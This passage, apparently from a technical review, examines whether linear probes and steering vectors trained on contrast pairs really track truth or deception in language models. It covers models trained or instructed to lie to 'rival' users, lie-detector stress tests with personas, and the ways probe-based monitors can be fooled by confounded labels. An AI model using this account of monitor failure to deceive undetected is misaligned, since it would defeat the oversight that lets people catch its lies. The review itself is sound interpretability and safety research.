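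Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe on ally trials only, perhaps because no examples of deception are available. Truth and the prescribed answer have the same label on every ally trial, so fitting a probe for the prescribed answer would use the same activations and labels and give the same weights. These data therefore cannot determine whether the result is a probe for truth or for the prescribed answer. The letter is not confounded with either, because the changing code makes it vary independently of the bit.

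The name starts to matter on rival trials, where the two labels are opposites. Jayabahu measures performance with the AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is guessing, and 0 is a perfect ranking in reverse. Let *s* be the score of the probe fitted on ally trials, $x_1$ a random rival trial on which the secret bit is 1, and $x_0$ one on which it is 0. Ties count as half, so

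$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} = P\left(s(x_1) > s(x_0)\right) + \tfrac12 P\left(s(x_1) = s(x_0)\right)$$

For the prescribed answer, the positive examples are the rival trials with a secret bit of 0:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = P\left(s(x_0) > s(x_1)\right) + \tfrac12 P\left(s(x_0) = s(x_1)\right)$$

One score must be higher than the other or the two must be equal, so these probabilities add up to one:

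$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1$$

This follows from the labels alone and holds for any model. If the probe has an AUROC of 0.01 for truth on rival trials, it has an AUROC of 0.99 for the prescribed answer. It still ranks the trials by something closely related to truth, but in reverse order.

A score far below 0.5 is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped representing the truth. Jayabahu mentions two earlier studies in which deception probes had AUROCs of about 0.37, one of them after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. Readers might take such results to mean that the model has learned to hide what it knows. Jayabahu does not show that aliasing caused these low scores, and the two studies used different labels and data from the game.

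### Fitting on both kinds of trial

Adding rival trials with truth labels to the fitting data separates truth from the prescribed answer. Jayabahu compared the two ways of fitting on several models. Some had learned to deceive by being rewarded for true answers to allies and false answers to rivals, while others were only instructed to deceive rivals. The table shows AUROCs for truth on new rival trials, computed from final-layer activations at the position just before the answer.

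| Model | Source of the deception | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on ally trials | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, three training runs | Reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second version | Reward | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
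| Mistral-7B | Reward | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first row, the probe fitted on ally trials ranked rival trials almost perfectly in reverse, while the probe fitted on both kinds of trial ranked them perfectly. The activations on rival trials therefore still contained the secret bit, even though the first probe's results seemed to show it was gone.

Each model in the last two rows gave every rival the same bit. Because the secret bit is random, that answer is false about half of the time, which can look like occasional deception. The ally-fitted probes ranked truth correctly in these models, so they did not follow the prescribed answer. Aliasing means that the fitting data cannot show which concept a probe will follow, not that the probe will follow the wrong one.

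The probe fitted on both kinds of trial also differs from the first probe by more than its sign. Truth equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, so no weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role can rank truth correctly on all trials. A probe that fits both kinds must use something else in the activations. In four reward-trained models, the cosine between the two probes' directions was above 0.9 at layers 4 and 8, but only 0.53 to 0.59 at the final layer.

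Jayabahu points out that the comparison is flawed because the second probe was fitted on about 700 examples and the first on about 350, with no comparison at equal numbers. The results show that a linear probe can recover the bit, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. All the main experiments also use a single game with one-letter answers.

A more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe could read a copy of it that the model carries forward through the layers. Jayabahu therefore built a version in which the model has to compute the bit. The prompt might state that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. Other prompts use the opposite rule, so the model needs both the quantities and the rule.

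When Gemma-2-9B was instructed to deceive, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial read the bit only at chance through layer 16 but reached 1.000 by layer 24. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe could read it by layer 4. This difference is evidence that the first probe was not reading a token copied from the prompt. At layers 8 and 16, probes could perfectly decode which quantity was larger and which rule applied, but not the bit, so the probe was probably not computing the bit itself from those two facts.

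In this version, however, the model did not deceive reliably. In one run it lied on 54.5% of rival trials and gave allies the right answer on only 73.3% of theirs, and the ally-fitted probe's AUROC fell no lower than 0.374. Three attempts to train a reliable deceiver with rewards failed. The most striking result, in which the model always lies to rivals and the probe's AUROC is near 0, therefore comes only from the version in which the prompt states the bit.

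The queue prompts give a second example of aliasing. If every prompt used to fit the probe has the "more than" rule, the bit is 1 exactly when the first quantity is larger. A probe fitted on such prompts had a perfect AUROC at layer 8. On prompts with the opposite rule, the same kind of probe had an AUROC of exactly 0 at layers 16 and 20.

### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers who compare several prompts or training checkpoints can fit a new probe for each or use one frozen probe throughout. Jayabahu tried both on Llama-3.1-8B with 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. The model's weights stayed the same, and the answers were plain digits without a code.

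New probes, each fitted on the ally trials for one instruction, had AUROCs for truth between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. The scores below chance don't show that some wordings made the model invert its representation of truth, because a probe fitted for one reference instruction scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14.

For one instruction, the refitted and frozen probes both classified new ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. The example of truth and compliance has the same problem, since many directions fitted the pairs equally well and disagreed only on new data. Differences in the model's behaviour do not explain why refitted probes scored so differently across instructions, because two instructions led the model to lie on almost the same share of rival trials, about 80%, but their refitted probes scored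 0.998 and 0.080.

A frozen probe can also fail. Jayabahu applied a probe fitted on both kinds of trial, with the bit stated in the prompt, to a reward-trained Gemma model that had to infer the bit. The frozen probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. If the frozen and refitted probes disagree, the researcher has to find out whether the activations changed or only the fit did.

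Jayabahu also steered with both kinds of direction, and the one that read out truth better had less effect on the answers. The test used layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B with an instruction to deceive, and measured the share of truthful answers on rival trials where the secret bit was 1. Depending on the strength and sign of the added vector, that share ranged from 16% to 93% with the direction fitted on ally trials, but only from 37% to 52% with the direction fitted on both kinds of trial. In the reward-trained Gemma model, the direction fitted on both kinds made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

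The two directions nearly coincided at layers 8 and 16 and had similar effects there. At layer 40, neither had much effect. Even the strong effect at layer 32 is hard to interpret, because every trial received the same vector, which may have pushed the model towards answering 1 regardless of the truth.

### Negated statements

An earlier case of aliasing involves the word "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explain in *Truth is Universal* that probes trained on affirmative statements such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany" often fail on negated ones such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". On affirmative statements, truth has the same labels as a second property, namely whether the claim is true with any "not" removed. On negated statements the two labels differ, as the labels for truth and the prescribed answer do on rival trials.

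Bürger and colleagues found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace. One of its directions follows truth in both kinds of statement, and the other depends on polarity, which is whether the statement contains a negation. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let π be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A simple model of the activation is then

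$$h = h_\pi + \tau g + \tau\pi p$$

where $h_\pi$ collects everything that does not depend on truth, *g* is the general truth vector and *p* the polarity-dependent one. The product τπ is 1 exactly when the claim without "not" is true. The average difference between true and false statements is

$$t_A = 2(g + p) \;\text{ for affirmative statements}, \qquad t_N = 2(g - p) \;\text{ for negated ones}$$

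Affirmative statements alone therefore give only the sum of the two vectors. With both affirmative and negated statements, the researcher can add $t_A$ and $t_N$ to get the direction of *g*, and subtract them to get that of *p*. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) computes the directions this way from four versions of each fact.

The model also shows when a probe fitted on affirmative statements ranks negated ones in reverse. If the probe uses $t_A$ as its direction, the average gap between its scores for true and false negated statements is

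$$t_A \cdot t_N = 4\left(\|g\|^2 - \|p\|^2\right)$$

This is negative when the polarity-dependent vector is longer than the general one. Which vector is longer seems to depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements. But in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, and they worked on both kinds only in the middle layers.

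The share of truth-related variance that each direction explains fits this account. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transition between layers more than a universal property of how language models represent truth.

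Schouten and Bloem recovered the two properties separately in Llama-2, using contrast pairs that varied both the country named in a statement about a city and whether the statement was negated. The first direction they found separated true statements from false ones, the second separated statements by whether the claim without "not" was true, and the third separated negated statements from those that weren't negated.

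### Models trained to make mistakes

Labelled examples can also fail to separate truth from the answer a model is about to give. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) studies this using 96 trained models, one for each combination of eight base models and twelve datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, they learned to accept a sum in "Bob" prompts only if its first digit was one too high.

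The researchers fitted probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They note that the fitting data do not determine whether such a probe detects the correct answer or what the model will say. In the middle layers, the probes' outputs usually still matched the correct answer, but in later layers they sometimes matched the model's false output.

Mallen and colleagues scored each method by how much it closed the gap between a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts and one trained on correct answers in Alice's. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, closed 89% of this gap on Bob's prompts. When trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it closed 75%. The correct answer was present even at the final layer, where a probe trained on correct labels for Bob's prompts had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's.

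These results suggest that choosing the right layer can sometimes make up for missing labels. Mallen and colleagues propose using the earliest layer at which a probe performs close to its best on data like its fitting data. But this relies on a pattern in how models process text, which the labels don't guarantee. In Jayabahu's reward-trained Llama, the ally-fitted probe ranked rival trials perfectly only at layers 10 to 13 of 32, and by layers 18 to 21 its AUROC was 0.

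### Honest and dishonest instructions

Many contrast pairs for honesty, including those of Zou and colleagues, vary an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The label then records which instruction the model received, which may differ from whether it lied. Jayabahu derives how often the two agree. Consider only questions on which the dishonest instruction calls for a lie, and let $d_{\text{honest}}$ and $d_{\text{dishonest}}$ be the shares of false answers under each instruction. If both instructions appear equally often, the rate of agreement is

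$$\gamma = \tfrac12\left[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{dishonest}}\right]$$

The labels agree when the model tells the truth under the honest instruction or lies under the dishonest one. If the model always obeys, γ is 1 and the two concepts are fully aliased, as happened with Gemma-2-9B in the game. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and on 68.8% under the dishonest one, so γ was about 0.785.

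Disobedient answers help distinguish a probe that detects lying from one that detects the instruction to lie. Jayabahu fitted probes on Gemma to detect the dishonest instruction, using four wordings each time and testing on the fifth. Only two of the five wordings produced at least 25 obedient and 25 disobedient answers to the dishonest instruction. For these two, the final-layer AUROCs for separating actual lies from truthful answers were 0.607 and 0.080, so the probes did not consistently score lies higher. Both the fitting and test wordings differed between the two results, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

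### Personas and three confounders

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test of lie detectors by asking models to play characters with false beliefs. The dataset has 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The 15 personas include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each model answered every question twice, falsely as the persona and correctly as a helpful assistant.

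Whether a model lies when it speaks as a flat-earther depends on how lying is defined. The study counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as its default assistant, whatever the persona believes. This choice is practical, since users see the same falsehood whether or not the persona believes it. A probe that tracks the persona's beliefs fails under this definition, although it might succeed under another.

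In the original responses, the system prompt alone reveals the label, because only the personas give false answers. To remove this cue, von Klinski and colleagues placed both the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt, as if the model had written each one. A probe must then rank "the Earth is round" above "the Earth is flat" even though the persona is a flat-earther.

They also built three datasets that set truth against one other property:

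- **Likelihood.** The model sees a quiz whose scoring rule rewards false answers, along with many earlier rounds answered falsely. The false answer to the next question is then much more likely than the true one.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. It adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The correct answer contradicts her belief and the wrong one matches it.
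- **Compliance.** The system prompt demands an integer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears in round brackets, as (13), and a wrong answer appears in the required form, as [11].

The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC of 1 means the probe ranks every true answer above every false one. Each row describes a probe's training data, and the first row is for a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues propose.

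| Training data | Original prompts | Shared persona prompt | Shared assistant prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statements and forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Simple statements, affirmative and negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True statements after honest or untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.602 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
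| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict facts in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |

The older probes score similarly on the original prompts but differ widely in the other columns. On the compliance test, all the older probes in the table scored close to 0, so they nearly always ranked the wrong answer in the right brackets above the right answer in the wrong brackets. One of them was trained on both affirmative and negated statements, which solved the problem of separating truth from polarity but did little to separate truth from compliance.

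The third row covers the method of Zou and colleagues. All of its training statements are true, even those that come after the untruthful instruction, so the probe was never trained on a false statement labelled as dishonest.

One older probe, fitted to a single question about whether the model was being deceptive, scored 0.956 on the compliance test but 0.196 on the original prompts and 0.000 on persona belief. Its high score therefore looks more like the result of ranking examples in reverse than a sign that it follows truth.

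The probe's score on the follow-up question depended strongly on the context. It was 0.991 when both answers came after the assistant prompt, where the true answer is also the likely and compliant one, but 0.328 when they came after the persona prompt, where likelihood and compliance favour the false answer.

The new probe's data add forced-opposite questions to the simple statements. In one example, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers supply both answers and label "Yes" as honest, although "No" is the obedient answer and receives more than 99% of the probability the model assigns to the two answers. A probe that followed compliance or likelihood would get these examples wrong.

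An ablation, which changes parts of a method to see what each contributes, supports this explanation. On the same two topics of simple statements, adding the forced-opposite questions raised the AUROC under shared persona prompts from 0.885 to 0.975, and the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000. The perfect compliance score is unsurprising, because truth and compliance also conflicted in the training data. The persona results are stronger evidence, because the probe did about equally well after the persona and assistant prompts. If it had learned to favour disobedient answers, it should have failed after the assistant prompt.

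In all three models, the new probe scored lowest on a fictional persona. Under shared prompts, its score for a wizard from the world of Harry Potter was 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3. The researchers suggest that models may mix facts about well-described fictional worlds with facts about the real one. On Gemma 3, the probe in the table's last row outperformed the new probe under shared persona prompts, averaging 0.934 against 0.900.

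On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored 1.000 on the original responses and on the tests for likelihood and persona belief, and 0.990 on the test for compliance, but only 0.171 under shared persona prompts. Resistance to these three confounders, at least as these datasets measure them, was therefore not enough to make the probe reliable. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that further confounders probably remain.

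One candidate is the persona's own view of whether its answer is honest. If a model playing a flat-earther calls the Earth round and is then asked whether it lied, it might well say "yes". Nora's private belief about a multiplication may be too mild an example to reveal the problem. Testing this would require a new dataset in which a persona's judgement of its own honesty conflicts with the truth.

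### What separate labels rule out

If a probe identifies truth with almost no mistakes on examples where truth and a rival concept have different labels, it is not simply following the rival in data of this kind. Like checks on contrast pairs, this test excludes only rivals that somebody thought to vary.

Combinations of concepts are harder to exclude. If truth, compliance and likelihood each take two values, there are eight combinations. When some of these never occur in the fitting data, many rules agree on the examples but differ on the missing combinations. In the forced-opposite questions, for example, a correct answer is always both disobedient and unlikely, so none is disobedient but likely. A linear probe may not need all eight combinations because it cannot express every possible rule, but the number of combinations doubles with each added concept.

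In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether the general truth direction might combine other features. Bürger replied that the study could not rule this out, because nobody can test every possible change in the data. However, a direction learned from simple statements also worked on new topics, new types of statement and lies the model itself produced in more realistic scenarios, which is evidence against this possibility.

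Truthfulness may also be more than one concept, as Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues suspected. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that different types of truth have partly overlapping sets of directions, some general and some specific to one type. It reports that probes trained on factual truth fail to detect sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and that probes trained on sycophancy fail on factual truth. Training on all the types together still produced a direction that worked across them. If the hypothesis is right, the kind of truth a probe detects depends partly on the examples used to train it.

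To separate truth from the answer a model gives, we need examples in which the model deceives and someone knows the right answer. Jayabahu notes that people building a monitor may have no such examples if they have not yet caught the model deceiving anyone. The experiments with allies and rivals don't show how to identify a truth probe without these examples.

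## Does steering with a contrast vector show that the vector represents the concept?

Steering seems to provide a way to test a contrast vector without further labels. If adding a vector for truth makes a deceptive model answer truthfully, the experiment shows that the vector affects the output. It doesn't establish that the model represents truth along that vector, because vectors that point in quite different directions might have the same effect, and adding this one might change other concepts as well as truth.

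### Components that do not reach the output

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the effects of steering cannot single out one direction. Let *o* be the list of scores, called logits, that the model gives to every possible next token, and suppose we add α*v* to the activation at some layer. If α is small, the logits change by approximately

$$\Delta o \approx \alpha J v$$

Here *J* is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each token and one column for each entry of the activation. It measures how strongly each logit responds to each entry. The null space of *J* is the set of vectors $v_0$ for which $Jv_0 = 0$. Adding such a vector to *v* does not change the output:

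$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

If there is one such direction, infinitely many vectors have the same effect as *v*.

For example, take an activation with two entries and a vocabulary of three tokens:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2\\ -1 & -2\\ 2 & 4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\-2\\4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

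Let the contrast vector for truth be (2, 0). Subtracting the invisible vector (2, −1) from it gives (0, 1). The two vectors are perpendicular, but each changes the logits by (2, −2, 4).

The contrast vector itself is still a definite quantity. If the true and false activations in every pair differ by (2, 0), their mean difference is (2, 0) and cannot be (0, 1). Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the researcher can read the activations at the layer in question, yet they call two vectors equivalent if they produce the same outputs. In the linear model, ideal pairs determine the encoding direction of truth, including any component that later layers ignore. The ambiguity matters more for a researcher who searches for a vector with a desired effect on the output, or who cites that effect as proof that the direction is right. (The paper also discusses changes of coordinates, but these require different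 weights, so they do not affect steering in a fixed model.)

### Is there a null space?

The matrix in the example has a null space because all its rows are multiples of (1, 2). If the last row were (2, 5), the vector (2, −1) would change the third logit by −1, and every nonzero vector would change at least one logit. Venkatesh and Kurapath give typical sizes of 50,000 tokens and 4,000 activation entries, so *J* would have 50,000 rows and 4,000 columns. It would have a null space only if its rows spanned fewer than 4,000 dimensions. The proof covers this case but does not show that it occurs in real models.

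Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that the null space takes up 86% to 94% of the activation space, but they based this on activations from 200 prompts, not on *J*. If each prompt contributes one activation, these can span at most 200 dimensions, whatever *J* is. Adding a direction in which activations rarely vary may still have a large effect. The estimate is also inconsistent with the ranks in the paper. A rank of 57 in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would leave a null space of 98.6%.

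*J* also differs between prompts, because the later layers are nonlinear. A component is undetectable across prompts only if it lies in the null space of *J* for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that more prompts would not help if they all shared the same null space, but whether they do has to be tested. More plausibly, many directions have small effects, in which case quite different vectors could steer almost equally well.

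### What the perturbation tests measured

In the latest version of the paper, Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed the mean difference *v* from 50 contrast pairs and drew random vectors $v_\perp$ perpendicular to it. They compared the trait scores of text steered with *v* and with $v + v_\perp$. On average, the scores differed by about 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other, both below 0.2, the conventional cutoff for a negligible difference.

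But a vector perpendicular to *v* isn't necessarily in the null space. In the example, (0, 1) is perpendicular to (2, 0) and has just as much effect. The trait scores would probably have been similar even if *J* had no null space. For small changes, adding a vector changes a trait score by the vector's dot product with *g*, the gradient of the score. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular to *g*, so if the cosine between *v* and *g* were 0.3, *v* would typically change the score about 19 times as much as a random vector of the same length.

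Venkatesh and Kurapath make a similar point when they compare *v* to a steady wind and the visible part of the random vector to turbulence. This may well be why the trait scores hardly changed, but it differs from the null-space explanation because the random vector does change the output, in ways that the trait score does not measure.

The logits support this reading. Random perpendicular vectors of the same length as *v* moved them 54% to 105% as far as *v* did, whereas a vector in the null space would not have moved them at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise another comparison, with a random vector *r* of the same length:

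$$R = \frac{\left\| o(v) - o(v+v_\perp) \right\|}{\left\| o(v) - o(r) \right\|}$$

They take ratios below 1 as support for their argument. But the two steering vectors in the numerator differ by $v_\perp$, which is as long as *v*. Those in the denominator differ by $v - r$, which is about $\sqrt2$ times as long because *v* and *r* are nearly perpendicular. A model equally sensitive to every direction would therefore have a ratio of about $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$, and the measured ratios were close to this.

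The paper also reports neither the length of *v* nor the trait scores of unsteered text. If *v* was too weak to change the trait, or if the text already had nearly the highest possible score, the scores would be about the same whichever vector was added. An earlier version of the paper, which tested three traits, gives a reason to suspect this. Adding the random vector without *v* gave scores between 96% and 102% of those with *v*. If the random vectors had really been in the null space, these would be the scores of unsteered text, and *v* would have had almost no effect. That version also repeated the main comparison on four kinds of prompt, and all 24 effect sizes were above 0.2, with a mean of 0.35.

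The low cosines between the paper's two extraction methods would support the argument only if both vectors steered equally well.

A direct test would measure *J* on many prompts, find the directions that affect the logits least, and add those to *v*. The logits should stay almost the same, while adding other vectors of the same length should change them.

Steering would not identify a unique direction even if there were no null space. For small changes, any vector with a positive dot product with the trait score's gradient *g* raises the score, and half of all directions meet this condition. An increase is therefore weak evidence about the direction. Comparing the vector's effect with those of random vectors of the same length gives stronger evidence, as does measuring what else the vector changes.

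### How reliably do contrast vectors steer?

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of prompt for computing steering vectors. Each type had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of the one intended. No type was clearly the best, even though the resulting vectors often pointed in different directions. These results are better evidence than the random perturbations are that steering does not identify a unique direction, because all seven types had a measured effect.

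Steering worked better when the difference vectors agreed with each other. A longer study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), measures this agreement as the average cosine between the individual difference vectors $\delta_i$ and the steering vector *v*:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\delta_i \cdot v}{\|\delta_i\|\,\|v\|}$$

Suppose a researcher studies sycophancy with two equally large sets of pairs. The pairs about flattery all have the difference vector (2, 0), and the pairs about agreeing with a user's mistakes all have (0, 2). The mean is (1, 1), and its cosine with every difference vector is only 0.71. Adding this mean vector produces a bit of both behaviours, so it may work poorly for either. In both studies, steering also worked better when the activations with and without the behaviour were more clearly separated.

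Researchers can check both properties before they steer, but neither shows which concept the vector represents. If truth and compliance change together in every pair, as in the earlier example, all the difference vectors are (5, 2). They agree perfectly, and the vector may steer very reliably, but it changes both concepts.

Failure to steer is also hard to interpret. *A sober look at steering vectors for LLMs* reports that the method of Panickssery and colleagues failed to steer many behaviours at any layer or strength. The model may still have the concept. In the game with allies and rivals, the direction that read out truth perfectly had little effect on the answers. Steering can also make a model generally worse. The post cites a study in which steering sometimes reduced the quality of answers to complex questions as much as halving the training compute would. A change in behaviour may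 therefore partly reflect damage to the model.

Results from one model may not hold for others. *Steering off Course* tested three related methods that do not rely on contrast pairs of this kind, on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many of the models did not improve, and some got worse.

### Does steering one concept leave others alone?

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, studied this with about 380,000 sentences generated from a grammar, which let them control and label each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, including the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from difference vectors.

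The autoencoders separated the concepts well by the usual measures. Most components predicted only one concept, but each concept was spread over several components, and probes typically needed about ten components to reach their best accuracy. From these results, one would expect changing a component to affect at most one concept.

To test this, Mueller and colleagues found the component that correlated most with each concept value, such as positive sentiment, and set it to five times its normal maximum. They then used probes on the final layer to measure how the log-odds of each value changed. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change in value *j* when they steered towards value *i*, the selectivity of the component is

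$$\frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ij}|}$$

where the sum runs over the values of the other concepts. A score of 1 means that the intended effect is as large as all the side effects combined.

Steering generally raised the intended value, but it often also changed unrelated concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and how strongly two of the concepts were correlated in the training data. For the sparse shift autoencoder, it ranged from 0.29 to 0.50. These scores look worse than they are because they divide the intended effect by the sum of up to nine side effects. With eight, a score of 0.5 means that the average side effect is a quarter of the intended effect. Still, a researcher who measured only sentiment would have missed that the same component also changed tense or subject area.

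Mueller and colleagues also steered two components at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so interactions between components did not cause the side effects. In the linear approximation, this is easy to explain, because

$$J(v_1 + v_2) = Jv_1 + Jv_2$$

for any two vectors, including vectors that each change several concepts. Additive effects are therefore no evidence that each vector controls a single concept.

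These experiments did not use mean-difference vectors, and they measured the outcome with probes rather than generated text. Setting a component to five times its maximum may also have produced activations unlike those the probes were trained on. Side effects don't prove that a direction is wrong, because later layers might change other features in response to a correct change. For example, changing the subject area might also change the sentiment if later layers associate one subject area with more positive language than another. Adding a direction that encodes one concept at a given layer may therefore change more than that concept in the output.

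### Does the model treat contrast directions differently from random ones?

Another kind of experiment measures how sensitive the model is to a direction, regardless of what the direction represents. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* rotated activations towards various directions at an early layer and measured how much the activations near the end of the model changed. Models tend to resist small disturbances, so the response stays low up to a certain angle and then rises. For most prompts in Gemma-2-9B, contrast directions for wealth and gender had a larger effect than random directions at every angle.

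This could simply mean that some regions of the activation space are more sensitive than others. The researchers therefore also tested whether the model responds more strongly to two contrast directions than to mixtures of them. Let *x* and *y* be the components of a disturbance along the two directions, each divided by the amount that breaks through when the researchers use that direction alone. The points at which mixtures break through roughly follow the curve

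$$|x|^p + |y|^p = 1$$

If *p* is 2, the curve is a circle, and a mixture breaks through at the same size as a pure direction. If *p* is larger, mixtures must be larger too. For an equal mixture, the required size is

$$\sqrt{x^2 + y^2} = 2^{\frac12 - \frac1p}$$

times that of a pure direction.

For 33 contrast directions, covering concepts such as gender, verb tense and different languages, the average *p* was 2.42 (95% confidence interval 2.29 to 2.62). The most informative control, directions made the same way but from randomly paired texts, averaged 2.05. Random directions and principal components of ordinary activations both averaged 2.03. The result for contrast directions held in six models. The effect is small, since at a *p* of 2.42 an equal mixture need only be about 6% larger than a pure direction.

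These results are evidence that contrast directions affect the model differently from arbitrary ones. But when the researchers searched for directions with a high *p*, they also found some that did not otherwise behave like features. A high *p* therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature. The test also cannot show whether a direction is labelled correctly. If truth and compliance were both features of the model, a compliance direction mislabelled "truth" would pass as easily as the real truth direction.

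### Which evidence supports which claim?

In their position paper on causality, Joshi and colleagues follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in distinguishing three kinds of claim. Evidence for one kind is not enough for the next. An observational claim is about what goes together when the model runs normally, for example that a probe can predict refusal from the activations. An interventional claim is about the average effect of a change the researcher makes, such as adding a vector. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, for example that a model that has just complied with a harmful request would have refused if a particular activation had been different.

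Steering experiments support interventional claims, such as the claim that adding *v* makes refusals more common on the tested prompts. Joshi and colleagues describe this as having found a control handle. To support the stronger claim that *v* is the model's own variable for refusal, they ask for evidence that the vector works on other kinds of text, affects only the intended concept, and combines predictably with the rest of the model's computation.

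Adding a vector also doesn't show that the model uses that direction when it isn't being steered. A researcher can test this by removing the component along *v* from ordinary activations. If the behaviour changes, the component contributed to it, at least on these prompts. If the behaviour stays the same, another part of the model may have compensated.

The table applies these distinctions to a truth vector:

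| Claim | Kind | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Truth can be decoded from the activations | Observational | A probe that is accurate on new examples |
| Adding *v* makes answers more truthful | Interventional | A larger increase over unsteered answers than random vectors of the same length produce |
| Adding *v* changes only truth | Interventional | Little change in other concepts that the researcher measures |
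| The model normally uses the component along *v* | Interventional | A change in ordinary answers when the researcher removes it |
| The model would have answered this question differently had it judged the statement false | Counterfactual | An edit to the same run that changes this judgement and nothing else |

A direction's label also depends on the contrast pairs, so Joshi and colleagues suggest treating the label as a property of the direction and the contrast set together, and testing it on other contrast sets.

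A researcher can rerun a prompt with an edited activation, keep everything else fixed, and see what that edit does to the model's answer. But to find out what the model would have answered had it judged a statement false, the researcher has to know which edit corresponds to that change in judgement. If the contrast vector mixes truth with compliance, adding it does not show the effect of changing the judgement alone, even on a single prompt.

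## How far can oversight rely on probes trained on contrast pairs?

People can monitor a model without knowing what it would have answered had it judged a statement false. They need only a detector that flags lies or sabotage more often than honest work, and a probe can do that even if it tracks a different concept. Suppose a probe trained to detect lies actually detects disobedience. If the model disobeys whenever it lies and obeys whenever it tells the truth, the probe makes no mistakes. Aliasing causes errors only when the two concepts differ, so the probe's value depends on how often they do.

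*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) distinguishes two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be useful alongside other auditing tools, which is possible even if it tracks general misbehaviour instead of lying. The strong hope is that it will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that the model is at least 95% likely not to believe it has a certain goal. Only the strong hope requires knowing which concept the probe tracks.

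### How well do probes detect deception?

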